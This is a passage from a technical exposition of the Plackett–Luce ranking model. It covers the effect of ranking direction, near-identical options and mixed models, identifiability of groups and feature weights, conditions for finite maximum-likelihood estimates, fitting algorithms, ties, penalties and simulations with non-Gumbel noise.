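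Luce discovered this conflict in 1959, and Block and Marschak extended his result. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if every option is equally attractive: the rankings in each direction come from a random utility model, they split into independent choices, and the direction doesn't affect the probabilities. In 1980 Yellott traced the conflict to the skew of the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the lowest utility is the same as changing the sign of every utility and choosing the highest, and a Gumbel variable with its sign changed is no longer Gumbel. Symmetric noise, such as normal noise, makes rankings reversible, but the probability of a ranking is then no longer a simple product. De Palma and Kilani reach the same impossibility by applying Luce's axiom to both best and worst choices, without assuming that people rank by independent choices.

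The correct formula depends on how people produce their rankings. A person who has one fixed set of utilities and lists the options from the bottom produces the same ranking as before, so the usual formula is correct. C then comes last with probability 64/105 (0.61), instead of the 4/7 (0.57) given by the worst-first formula. A person who judges afresh which option is worst at each step follows the worst-first formula. To fit that formula, the analyst reverses every ranking, estimates the weights as usual and changes their signs.

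Yellott found by computer search that, with three options, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.05 in the probability of any ranking. He thought a difference this small was practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That seems too pessimistic for large surveys. In the running example, 200 rankings built from the top would typically be about 200 times as probable under the correct formula as under the other. But this calculation assumes that the rest of the model is exactly right, and replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise changes the probabilities by up to nearly three percentage points. If people fill in the lower ranks carelessly, or if the weights differ by rank, that could also be mistaken for an effect of ranking direction.

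Asking everyone to rank from the top is simplest if the analyst plans to use the usual formula. Surveys that ask for the best and then the worst option combine ranking from the top with ranking from the bottom. According to De Palma and Kilani, most software for such surveys multiplies an ordinary first-choice probability by a worst-choice probability based on 1/worth among the remaining options. This product agrees with the ranking formula when there are three options, because the remaining choice is between two, but generally not when there are four or more.

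### Options that are nearly the same

The economist Gerard Debreu made the standard objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's work. Adding a near-copy of one option should mainly reduce that option's share of choices, but the axiom makes every existing option's share fall by the same proportion. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), a paper on machine-learning models that choose among options, measures the same failure and calls it option splitting.

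*The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) gives the usual illustration, in which a traveller takes a car half the time and a bus half the time. The bus route has a red bus and a blue bus that leave together and are equally good, so each carries the traveller a quarter of the time. If the blue bus goes out of service, the model predicts that the traveller will take the car two thirds of the time. In reality, someone who doesn't care about the colour would take the red bus instead.

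Full rankings show the problem. Suppose a train and the two buses all have the same worth. The model then gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. The train is between the buses in two of these rankings, so the model separates the buses a third of the time. A traveller who sees the buses as the same thing would rank them next to each other, with the train first or last.

Any independent and identically distributed noise makes all six rankings of three options with equal systematic utility equally likely, so the error is not specific to the Gumbel distribution. It comes from giving each bus independent noise, even though whatever the analyst failed to measure about one bus, such as its comfort, is probably also true of the other. The same assumption seemed harmless in the drinks example only because every drink had the same number of copies.

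Near-identical options also make the data look more informative than they are. When a person who prefers trains ranks train A above buses B and B′, the likelihood treats this as separate noisy judgements about the two buses, though the person may have made only one. Simulations with near-identical options can measure how much this distorts the estimated weights.

Several models avoid the problem by describing which options are similar. In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972), a person repeatedly picks a feature and discards the options that lack it, so options with the same features tend to be kept or discarded together. Nested logit puts similar options into groups. In the bus example, as *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) explains, one set of values determines the choice between bus and train, and another the choice between the red and blue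 bus. Both approaches require the analyst to specify what makes options similar.

### Letting the weights vary between people

A more general reply keeps the ranking formula for each person but lets the feature weights differ between people. Some travellers like trains and others like buses, so a person who ranks one bus high will probably rank the other high too. If f(β) is the density of the weights in the population, the probability of a ranking is

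P(1, 2, …, m) = ∫ { ∏ₖ exp(β·xₖ) / [exp(β·xₖ) + … + exp(β·xₘ)] } f(β) dβ

If the population consists of k groups, each with its own feature weights, the integral in the mixed version of the model becomes a sum over the groups, weighted by their sizes. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) defines this finite mixture for the Plackett–Luce model with features.

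The whole product must be inside the integral because a person keeps the same weights throughout a ranking. Suppose each bus has a worth of 1, and the train has a worth of 10 for half the travellers and 1/10 for the other half. Someone who ranks a bus first has an 85% chance of belonging to the group that prefers buses, so the other bus is likely to come second. The train ends up between the buses in 12% of rankings. Averaging each stage over the whole population and then multiplying the averages would give 28%, not far below the original third.

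| Position of the train | First | Between the buses | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it a worth of 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Half give it 10, half 1/10 | 0.440 | 0.119 | 0.440 |
| Half give it 100, half 1/100 | 0.493 | 0.015 | 0.493 |
| The buses count as one option | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The mixed model does not impose IIA on the population. In the second row of the table, the train and one bus split first choices evenly when they are the only options. Adding the second bus raises the odds of the train over either bus to about 1.6. Debreu argued for a change in this direction, according to *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), although the odds should rise to 2 if the buses are complete duplicates.

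The mixed model only partly fixes the problem, because IIA still holds for each person. A traveller who gives the train and the buses equal worth still ranks the train between the two buses a third of the time. The model keeps similar options together only if tastes differ widely compared with the noise and a feature whose weight varies between people distinguishes those options from the rest. In the example, that feature records whether an option is a train. Letting the weights vary by rank instead would not help, since everyone would still share the same weights at each rank.

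Mixing also handles people who give several rankings. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's rankings inside the integral, so rankings that reflect the same person's taste no longer count as evidence from different people.

The integral generally has no simple formula, so a program approximates it by drawing many values of β, calculating the ranking probability for each and taking the average. The analyst must also choose a form for f and estimate more unknowns, as *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* notes. With five features, the basic model has five unknown weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution with unrestricted correlations, there are 20 unknowns: five means, five variances and ten covariances.

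The estimated weights also become harder to interpret because they are relative to the size of the noise. Variation in them may reflect differences in how consistently people choose as well as in their tastes.

### Recovering the groups from rankings

We can use a finite mixture to learn the groups in a population and what each of them wants only if the model is identifiable, meaning that no two sets of groups give the same ranking probabilities unless they differ only in how the groups are numbered. If the model is not identifiable, we cannot tell which set is right even with an unlimited number of rankings.

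*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning from people's rankings of AI-written texts, gives an example of two populations ranking four options. In the first population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only three of the options, the two populations give the same data, because for any three options the same two orders appear equally often in both. The populations can be told apart if people rank all four.

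In the plain Plackett–Luce model, each group has its own free worths. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of k such groups is not identifiable when the number of options m is at most 2k − 1. Two groups therefore need at least four options, and they also proved that four are enough.

The proof uses groups that differ only in the worth they assign to one option and give all the others equal worth. Such a group's rankings are informative only in where they place that option, and there are only m places. If 2k is greater than m, the position probabilities of 2k such groups must be linearly dependent. The proof shows that the groups can be chosen so that a weighted combination of k of them exactly matches a weighted combination of the other k, which gives two different mixtures with the same ranking probabilities.

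These counterexamples are very special, so statisticians also use a weaker standard. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which must hold for every set of parameter values, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that make up a negligible part of the parameter space. Zhao, Piech and Xia proved generic identifiability for m ≥ 6 options and at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups. With ten options, this covers up to 24 groups, whereas strict identifiability already fails with six groups.

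In an Irish election study, Claire Gormley and Brendan Murphy fitted four groups to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. With four groups, strict identifiability fails for seven or fewer candidates, even though with five the model has only 19 unknowns and the possible rankings supply 119 independent probabilities. The generic identifiability result doesn't cover five candidates either, since it requires at least six. Zhao, Piech and Xia warned that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well, though they did not show that one exists.

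The groups can be harder to recover from less complete data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two groups are generically identifiable from full rankings of four or more options. For pairwise comparisons, where each answer may come from a different person, their proof requires at least five options. A ranking is more informative because all its comparisons come from one person, and so from one group.

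With features, the groups' weights are identifiable if the groups' worths are identifiable without features and the differences in features between options vary enough to separate the weights. Zhao, Liu and Xia proved this for data that include full rankings, which settles the case of two groups and four or more options. They left the case of three or more groups open.

Lack of identifiability matters less for prediction than for interpretation. Two mixtures with the same probabilities for the kind of rankings used to fit them give the same forecasts for such rankings. They can still imply different preferences within the population, and their forecasts can differ for larger sets of options. In the four-option example, both populations give the same probability to every ranking of three options, but completely different probabilities to rankings of all four.

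## Finding the feature weights from full rankings

When everyone shares the same feature weights, the log-likelihood has a much simpler shape than it has for a mixture. Every local maximum is also a global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps increasing the log-likelihood cannot get stuck at a worse one. However, very different weights may fit equally well. The log-likelihood may also keep rising as the weights grow, so that no finite weights fit best.

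### Slope and curvature

At each stage, the log-likelihood gains the chosen option's systematic utility and loses the logarithm of the total worth of the options still available. The slope of the first term with respect to β is the chosen option's feature vector. The slope of the second is an average of the available options' feature vectors, in which each option counts in proportion to its worth. The gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights, is therefore

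∇ log L(β) = Σ (x_chosen − x̄), with x̄ = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ

The outer sum runs over all stages of all rankings, and pⱼ is option j's share of the worth available at that stage.

In the running example, A, B and C have features (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose one person ranks them A, B, C, and the weights start at zero, so all worths are equal. At the first stage, A's features minus the average of all three are (1/3, −2/3). At the second, B's features minus the average of B and C are (1/2, 0). The gradient is the sum of these differences, (5/6, −2/3), so raising the first weight and lowering the second makes the ranking more probable.

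At the maximum of the log-likelihood, the gradient is zero, and the features of the chosen options add up to the totals the model predicts. For example, the model fitted to the Dutch personnel managers' rankings predicts that they pick an applicant with good grades at as many stages as they did. In their work on models with features, Zhao and colleagues show that each stage's expected contribution to the gradient is zero at the true weights. With many rankings, the average gradient at the true weights is therefore close to zero, so the maximum should lie near them.

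A small change in β changes each share pⱼ in proportion to pⱼ(xⱼ − x̄). The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is therefore

H(β) = −Σ Σⱼ pⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ

The inner sum is the covariance matrix of the features when one available option is drawn, with option j having probability pⱼ. Along any direction v, the curvature is minus the sum over stages of the variance of v·x. A variance is never negative, so the surface never bends upwards. This means it is concave, and any local peak is the highest point.

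The formula also shows which stages are informative. If one option has nearly all the available worth, the variance is close to zero and the stage adds almost no curvature. A stage also gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value for every remaining option. For instance, after A has come first, the choice between B and C does not help estimate the second weight, because both have one unit of the second feature.

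### Which weights can be identified

The surface is level along a direction v only if v·x is the same for all available options at every stage. Since the first stage of each ranking includes every option, checking that stage is enough. We take one option in each ranking as a baseline, subtract its features from those of the others, and write the differences as the columns of a matrix with one row per feature. Zhao and colleagues prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when this matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The log-likelihood is strictly concave, with no level direction, under exactly the same condition. In the running example, with A as the baseline, the columns are (0, 1) and (−1, 1), so the condition holds.

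The theorem covers top-l rankings of any length. First choices alone identify the same weights as full rankings, and the lower ranks only make the estimates more precise.

If everyone ranks the same m options and the features do not depend on the person, the matrix has only m − 1 distinct columns. Rankings of ten cars can then determine at most nine weights, even with a million respondents. Showing different cars to different people removes this limit.

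If a feature has the same value for every option in a ranking, that ranking contributes only zeros to the feature's row of the matrix. If this happens in every ranking, the whole row is zero and the feature's weight can take any value. Stata's command checks for such features and drops them. Redundant features also leave weights undetermined, but they are harder to spot. For example, if a survey lists a car's price before tax, the tax and the total price, raising the first two weights by some amount and lowering the third by the same amount leaves every car's utility unchanged.

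The theorem also requires the noise scale to be fixed at 1. Estimating the scale as well would add a direction along which the likelihood is constant.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car maker that studies two customers, with normalised incomes of 0.5 and 1, and two cars. The first car has a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.2, and the second has a price of 1 and a fuel economy of 0.5. The model's features are income times price and income times fuel economy. Consider two sets of weights:

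| | Weights (−1, 8/3) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a higher price | Repels richer people more | Attracts richer people more |
| Second car's lead, income 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second car's lead, income 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability that the richer customer prefers the second car | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two sets of weights give identical probabilities for every answer these customers could give. More customers would not help, because the second car is both more expensive and more economical, and every comparison mixes the two differences in the same proportion. The company could still predict new customers' preferences, as Zhao and colleagues note, but only between these two cars. Suppose it launched a third car with a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.5. The richer customer would prefer it to the second car with probability 0.60 under the first set of weights and 0.40 under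 the second. The company could find out which set is right by collecting rankings that include the third car.

The example also contradicts a condition that Dirk Schäfer and Eyke Hüllermeier published in 2018, which required only that no feature be constant. In practice the rank condition is mild. In a survey of sushi preferences, Zhao and colleagues found that a random sample of ten people rarely violated it, and that the probability of a violation fell exponentially as the sample grew.

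Analysts sometimes give each option its own free worth as well as the weighted features. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) show in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* that features that stay the same in every ranking then add nothing to the fit, because the free worths can absorb them. Features that vary between rankings, such as whether a team is playing at home, can still improve it.

### When no finite weights fit best

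Full row rank guarantees that the surface has at most one highest point, but it may have none. Suppose the data consist of the single ranking A, B, C. Raising β₁ and lowering β₂ makes both of its stages more probable. The ranking's probability is 0.49 at weights of (1, −1), 0.91 at (3, −3) and 0.99 at (5, −5). It approaches 1 without reaching it, so there is no maximum. In ordinary logistic regression, the same problem is called separation.

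Now suppose a second person ranks the options C, A, B. Write a for exp(β₁) and b for exp(β₂). Relative to A, the three worths are 1, b and b/a, so the two rankings have probabilities

P(A, B, C) = 1/(1 + b + b/a) × a/(a + 1)

P(C, A, B) = (b/a)/(1 + b + b/a) × 1/(1 + b)

Setting the slopes of the log of their product to zero gives one equation for each weight:

2b/(a + ab + b) = a/(a + 1)

2b(a + 1)/(a + ab + b) = 1/(1 + b)

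Multiply the first equation by a + 1. Its left side is now the same as that of the second, so a = 1/(1 + b), or b = 1/a − 1. It follows that a + ab + b = 1/a. Putting this into the first equation gives 2b(a + 1) = 1, and replacing b by 1/a − 1 gives

2a² + a − 2 = 0

The positive solution is a = (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.781, which gives b = (√17 − 3)/4, or about 0.281. The estimated weights are the logarithms of a and b, about (−0.25, −1.27).

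The matching rule confirms the result. Over the four stages, the chosen options have a total of seven units of the first feature and two of the second, and the fitted model predicts the same totals. It ranks A, B and C first with probabilities 0.61, 0.17 and 0.22.

The true weights in the running example are (0.69, −0.69), so the estimate of the first weight has the wrong sign. Inverting the negative Hessian of the log-likelihood at its maximum and taking square roots of the diagonal gives rough standard errors of about 1.4 for both weights. Two rankings give a finite estimate here, but they are far too few to make it useful.

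### The condition for a finite estimate

For any observed preference, let d be the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. The probability of a stage can then be written as

1/(1 + Σ exp(−β·d))

where the sum runs over all the options that the chosen one beat at that stage, including any that the person left unranked.

A unique finite maximum exists exactly when no nonzero direction v has v·d ≥ 0 for every observed preference. Suppose there is such a direction. Moving along it never raises any of the exponentials, so no stage becomes less probable. If v·d is positive for at least one preference, the likelihood keeps rising along v and has no finite maximum. If v·d is zero for all of them, the likelihood is constant along v and the weights are not identifiable. Now suppose instead that every direction v has v·d < 0 for some preference. Moving far enough in any direction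 then drives the probability of some stage toward zero, and the log-likelihood falls without limit. Since the log-likelihood is concave, it must have a finite maximum, which is unique because the log-likelihood is not constant along any direction.

The ranking A, B, C gives the differences (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), and the vector (1, −1) has a positive inner product with each. Adding the ranking C, A, B introduces the opposite differences for A and C and for B and C. A weight vector can then have a nonnegative inner product with every difference only if it gives A, B and C equal utility, and only the zero vector does that.

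In *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the condition for a larger model, with both features and free worths, as follows: for every nonzero direction, at least one observed preference must contradict it. Dong and colleagues had already proved a necessary and sufficient condition for that model. With two features, an analyst can check the condition by drawing each d as an arrow from the origin. If some line through the origin has no arrows on one side, there is no unique finite estimate. With more features, the analyst can use linear programming.

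For the plain model, in which options have free worths and no features, the condition is that every option must be connected to every other by a chain of wins and by a chain of losses, as Turner and colleagues explain. In the 2002 NASCAR season, four of 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, so their estimated log worths would be minus infinity. A model with features can avoid this problem because it can use the results of drivers with similar features to estimate the worth of a driver who always loses.

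Zhao and colleagues instead place a condition on each feature separately. Their Assumption 1 requires two people to disagree about some pair of options, with one preferring the option that has more of the feature and the other preferring the option that has less. They state in Lemma 1 that the estimate is then finite.

This is false. Suppose two people each compare two options, whose features differ between the two people. The first person's preferred-minus-rejected difference is (3, −1), and the second's is (−1, 3). They contradict each other on both features, so the assumption holds. The matrix of differences also has full row rank. But along the direction (1, 1), both preferred options lead by 2 for every unit moved. At weights of (t, t), the likelihood is

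1/(1 + exp(−2t))²

which is 0.25 at t = 0, 0.78 at t = 1 and 0.995 at t = 3. It keeps rising towards 1, so there is no finite maximum.

The proof of Lemma 1 sends a single weight to infinity and shows that some observed choice becomes impossible. This argument works if the other weights stay fixed. Here both weights grow together, and each offsets the effect that would make an observed choice impossible if the other grew alone. An analyst who relied on the feature-by-feature check could therefore accept a data set whose best-fitting weights are infinite.

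### How close the estimate is to the truth

Zhao and colleagues also bound the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. Given n people who each rank m options with d features, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ √(8(m − 1)²c²d ln(2d/δ)) / (λ√n)

Here c is the difference between the largest and smallest feature values in the data, and λ is the smallest curvature per ranking, in any direction, between the true weights and the estimate. The bound has √n in its denominator, so an analyst needs four times as many people to halve it. A small λ means the surface is nearly flat in some direction, usually because two features almost always rise and fall together.

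The factor m − 1 is misleading because it makes long rankings look worse than short ones, even though extra stages also add curvature and so raise λ. The proof also allows for the worst case, in which the random errors of all the stages in a ranking point the same way. At the true weights these errors are uncorrelated, so a finer argument would replace m − 1 with √(m − 1).

The bound is very loose, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. For 1,000 rankings of the running example, with δ = 0.05 and λ evaluated at the true weights, the bound is about 5.9. The usual large-sample approximation, based on the Hessian, gives a typical error of about 0.09.

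The theorem also relies on Assumption 1, which doesn't ensure that an estimate exists, and on a λ that depends on where the estimate lies. A curvature above a fixed κ everywhere within distance r of the true weights solves both problems. The gradient at the true weights shrinks as data accumulate. Once its length is below κr/2, the surface is lower at every point at distance r than at the true weights. The peak must then lie within that distance, so a finite estimate exists and approaches the true weights as n grows.

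For any sample size, there is some chance that no finite estimate exists. In the running example, all N people give the ranking A, B, C with probability (8/21)ᴺ, which is tiny for large N but never zero. The average error of an unrestricted estimate is therefore infinite, so results about average error require a limit on the size of the worths.

*Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) proves such a result for full rankings without features. If every log worth is within B of zero, the expected squared error, summed over all m options, is at most a constant times m/n, where n is the number of rankings. The average error per option therefore depends on the number of rankings and hardly at all on the number of options. No method can improve on this rate, because it matches a known lower bound. But the constant contains exp(4B), which is about 55 when B is 1 and about 160,000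 when B is 3, so the guarantee is weak when some options almost never win.

In *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Han and Xu (2023) study data with many options where each ranking covers only a few. They prove that the largest estimation error among the options goes to zero if the comparisons connect the options well enough, and that the errors are approximately normal under further conditions. Their results cover the full likelihood and simpler substitutes, including one that breaks rankings into pairs.

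Standard errors from the Hessian assume that the rankings are independent. In the personnel data, 22 managers supplied 29 rankings because some judged applicants for more than one job. Stata can correct for dependence between rankings by the same manager by adding up each manager's contributions to the gradient and then measuring how much these sums vary.

### Climbing to the maximum

Newton's method uses both the slope and the curvature. It fits a quadratic surface to the log-likelihood at the current weights and jumps to the top of that:

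β_new = β − H(β)⁻¹ ∇ log L(β)

For the rankings (A, B, C) and (C, A, B), the gradient at zero is (1/6, −5/6). The first step leads to (−0.160, −1.251) and the second to (−0.248, −1.270), which is within 0.001 of the exact answer. Programs usually shorten a step that would lower the likelihood.

Stata fitted the model to the eight rankings for research posts in four steps. The log-likelihood started at −95.41, its value at zero weights, and rose to −71.00, −68.05, −67.91 and −67.906. Zero weights make all possible rankings equally likely. The example data include ten applicants per ranking, of whom the manager ranked six, so there are 151,200 possible rankings and the starting log-likelihood is 8 × log(1/151,200) = −95.41.

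When there is no finite maximum, Newton's method keeps increasing the weights by a roughly constant amount while the log-likelihood barely changes. The program may stop and report whatever weights it has reached, so very large weights with even larger standard errors are a warning sign.

The minorise–maximise method, which David Hunter applied to the model in 2004, needs no matrices. At each step it replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that lies below it everywhere and touches it at the current estimate. Maximising the simpler function cannot lower the likelihood. For free worths, a straight line replaces each logarithm of total worth, and the update is

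new wᵢ = (stages that option i won) / Σ (1/W)

where the sum runs over the stages at which option i was available and W is the total worth there under the current estimate. In the example, A won two stages. At equal worths of 1, A was available twice among three options and once among two, so its new worth is 2/(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2), or about 1.71.

With three options and two identifiable weights, the free worths describe the same model as the features, so the two methods should reach the same first-place probabilities for A, B and C:

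| Step | Newton's method | Minorise–maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.617, 0.176, 0.207 | 0.541, 0.189, 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.609, 0.171, 0.219 | 0.586, 0.178, 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.610, 0.171, 0.219 | 0.601, 0.174, 0.225 |

Minorise–maximise takes more steps, but each step takes little computation, even with thousands of options. It is less convenient with features, because the worths of options that share weights cannot change separately. Liu and colleagues use a model with both free worths and feature weights. They alternate between minorise–maximise updates for the free worths and a gradient method for the feature weights.

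### Using software for survival data

The ranking formula has the same form as Cox's partial likelihood, so an analyst can also fit the model with software written for survival data. In the Cox model, patient i's risk of dying at any moment is exp(β·xᵢ) times a baseline risk that all patients share, and the baseline cancels from the partial likelihood.

To use the identity, the analyst treats each option as a patient and its rank as its time of death, so the best option dies first. Options a person left unranked become patients who were still alive when the study ended. Each ranking must be a separate stratum, a group with its own baseline risk, so that the program never compares one person's options with another's. Stata's command works this way, following a 1994 paper by Paul Allison and Nicholas Christakis.

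Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, compares the two formulas and calls their connection relatively little known. The derivation treats utility as the survival time, so the best option comes last. But the formulas match only if a higher utility means a shorter survival time, as in Stata's version.

The direction of the ranking also matters in practice. In Stata's command, a higher number means a better option, but many surveys record the best option as 1. Unless the user selects the setting for such data, the program fits a model that builds the ranking from the worst option up, and changing the signs of the weights afterwards does not correct the result. In Stata's example, which uses only the ranked applicants, the weight on good grades is 1.98 with the correct direction and −1.21 with the reverse.

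In 2019, Turner and colleagues timed several packages for the statistical language R on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The fastest fitted the plain model in 0.1 seconds, and the slowest took 84 seconds. ROlogit, which uses the Cox method, took 11 seconds. Of the six main packages they compared, only ROlogit accepted features of the options.

### Ties

One of the Dutch managers sorted six applicants into a best group of three and a "still acceptable" group of three, without ranking the applicants within either group. Gumbel utilities are never exactly equal, so the model treats a tie as an order that the person did not report. By default, Stata adds up the probabilities of all the strict orders that fit the answer. For this manager, there are 6 × 6 = 36 such orders.

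Breslow's and Efron's approximations avoid the sum. Suppose someone ties A and B ahead of C, and the three options have worths of 4, 2 and 1. The exact probability is 0.61. Breslow's method leaves both tied options in both denominators, which gives 2 × (4 × 2)/(7 × 7), or 0.33. Efron's method removes half of their combined worth from the second denominator, which gives 2 × (4 × 2)/(7 × 4), or 0.57, and is closer in this example. The exact sum is rarely hard to compute when people rank twenty options or fewer, but Stata cannot combine it with standard errors that correct for repeated rankings by the same person.

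These methods do not suit a contest that can end in a true draw. Turner and colleagues give a draw its own worth, equal to the geometric mean of the tied options' worths times a parameter estimated from the data. In a taste test of six brands of chocolate pudding, the fitted parameter was about 0.75, which implies that two equally good brands would tie 27% of the time.

### Penalising large weights

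A penalty on large weights makes the estimate finite for any data. The most common is the ridge penalty, which subtracts (θ/2)‖β‖² from the log-likelihood for some chosen θ > 0 and ensures that the result has exactly one finite maximum. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), which fits the plain model to product rankings produced by AI systems, adds this penalty because a concave log-likelihood may not have a finite maximum.

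The size of the estimate may then come mostly from the penalty. For the single ranking A, B, C, θ = 1 gives weights of (0.55, −0.49) and θ = 0.1 gives (1.74, −1.73). The analyst's choice of θ determines the size of these weights, while their signs come from the ranking. The penalty also depends on the features' units, so analysts usually put the features on a common scale first.

Turner and colleagues get a similar effect by adding invented data. Their package adds a "ghost" option that wins and loses against every real option, and each result counts as half an observation by default. This connects all the options and pulls their worths towards one another. The effect is small in a large data set, and it usually makes the estimates more accurate.

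Full row rank is impossible when there are more features than independent differences between options. Liu and colleagues assume that at most s of the weights are nonzero. The difference between two such sets of weights has at most 2s nonzero entries, so it is enough for every group of up to 2s features to pass the rank test, after allowing for the free worths. To find the nonzero weights, they use a lasso penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. In simulations with 1,000 features, of which 30 or 50 mattered, the method almost never selected an irrelevant feature. It found all the relevant ones only when their weights were large enough, and the size required fell as the amount of data grew.

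They then applied the method to 1,114 horse races in Hong Kong, with 2,879 candidate features. In races held back for testing, the penalised model picked the winner 19.2% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a model without features and 16.2% for one that used every feature. These percentages are consistent with 44, 38 and 37 correct picks in a test set of 229 races. A gap of six or seven races could easily be luck.

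## Calculated and simulated tests of the model

The true feature weights behind real rankings are unknown, so analysts test the model with calculations and simulations in which they choose the weights and the noise. They then check how closely the fitted model recovers the weights. Including lower ranks in the fit makes the estimates much more precise when the data come from the model. If the noise isn't Gumbel, the estimates change with the number of ranks used, even if everyone ranks with perfect care.

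### How much the lower ranks add

The curvature of the log-likelihood measures the information in the data, and more information means smaller standard errors. It is easiest to calculate at weights of zero, where every available option is equally likely to come next. Suppose each option's features are an independent draw from a distribution with covariance matrix V. A stage with k options then carries, on average, information of

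(1 − 1/k) V

The factor is below 1 because the k options vary less around their own average than around the average of the whole distribution. A full ranking has stages with m, m − 1, …, 2 options, which add up to

[m − H(m)] V, where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

For ten options, this gives:

| Data from one person | Information (multiples of V) | Standard error relative to a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
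| One pair | 0.50 | 3.76 |
| First choice | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| Top 3 | 2.66 | 1.63 |
| Top 5 | 4.35 | 1.27 |
| Top 7 | 5.90 | 1.09 |
| Full ranking | 7.07 | 1 |

The second stage is almost as informative as the first, and even the choice between the last two options adds 0.5. A full ranking from one person gives about as much information as first choices from eight people, or a single pairwise comparison from each of fourteen people.

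The ranking also contains 45 pairs, which would provide 22.5 units of information if they were independent. But they overlap, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent therefore gets standard errors only about half as large as they should be. The estimated weights lose little precision. At zero weights, fitting the pairs keeps 3m(m − 1)/(4(m + 1)) units of information, or 6.14 for ten options, which is 87% of the information in the full ranking.

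When the weights are not zero, adding the second stage to the first improves the estimates of some weights more than others. In the running example, at the true weights, it cuts the variance of the first weight's estimate by 61% but that of the second by only 29%. The reduction is smaller for the second weight because A usually comes first, and the remaining choice between B and C gives no information about that weight.

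Zhao and colleagues measured the gain by simulation. They used ten options and ten features, with feature values between −1 and 1 and weights between −2 and 2, and averaged the results over 2,000 trials. They fitted the model to first choices, top-3, top-5 and full rankings. The error fell as they added people, and longer rankings gave more accurate estimates but took more computing time. Top-7 rankings did almost as well as full ones. The calculation at zero weights gives a mean squared error 20% higher for top-7 rankings than for full ones, but it is only a rough guide here, because with such large weights the systematic utilities vary more than the noise.

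The formula roughly matches the results of a second simulation, in Yan and Yoo's *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (2014). By the formula, a full ranking of five options should carry 3.4 times as much information as a first choice. In their runs with Gumbel noise, estimates from first choices had 3.1 to 3.3 times the variance of estimates from full rankings. Estimates from 100 full rankings varied about as much as those from 300 first choices.

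Extra ranks always help in these simulations, but they may not help with real rankings. When Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it predicted new rankings best after learning from only the top six or seven places. They suggested this was because people have no strong preferences among the kinds they dislike. The lower ranks could also be misleading if the actual noise isn't Gumbel.

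### When the noise is not Gumbel

Yan and Yoo work through an example in which everyone ranks consistently but the noise is uniform. Three options have systematic utilities of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. The noise is equally likely to take any value between −2.221 and 2.221, which gives it the same variance as standard Gumbel noise. Each person draws one utility for each option and reports the resulting order. The probabilities are exact fractions:

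| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 44/96 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 20/96 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20/96 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 5/96 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5/96 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2/96 |

The three options come first with probabilities 64/96, 25/96 and 7/96. Now fit the usual model to an unlimited number of first choices, with a free utility for each option and option 3's utility set to zero. There are two unknowns and two independent shares, so the fit can match the shares exactly, even though the noise is wrong. The estimates are

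ln(64/7) ≈ 2.213 and ln(25/7) ≈ 1.273

The first is nearly correct and the second is about 15% too high. If a few features describe many options, there are fewer unknowns than shares, so the match is usually only approximate. Maximum likelihood still brings the predicted shares as close to the true ones as the model allows, with closeness measured by the likelihood.

Fitting the same model to full rankings gives 1.845 and 0.882. Both estimates have shrunk towards zero, as they often do in real surveys, even though nobody in the example ranks second place carelessly. The fit no longer matches the first choices. Option 1's predicted share is 0.649 instead of 0.667, and option 3's is 0.103 instead of 0.073.

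The cause is the choice of second place. Under IIA, the first-choice shares also determine the odds at the second stage, but with uniform noise those odds are wrong:

| Ranked first | Contest for second place | True probability | First-choice fit | Full-ranking fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 over 3 | 0.688 | 0.781 | 0.707 |
| Option 2 | 1 over 3 | 0.800 | 0.901 | 0.864 |
| Option 3 | 1 over 2 | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.724 |

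The second choices are closer to even than the first choices imply. A single pair of utilities cannot fit both stages, and the best overall fit lies between the utilities that would fit each stage separately.

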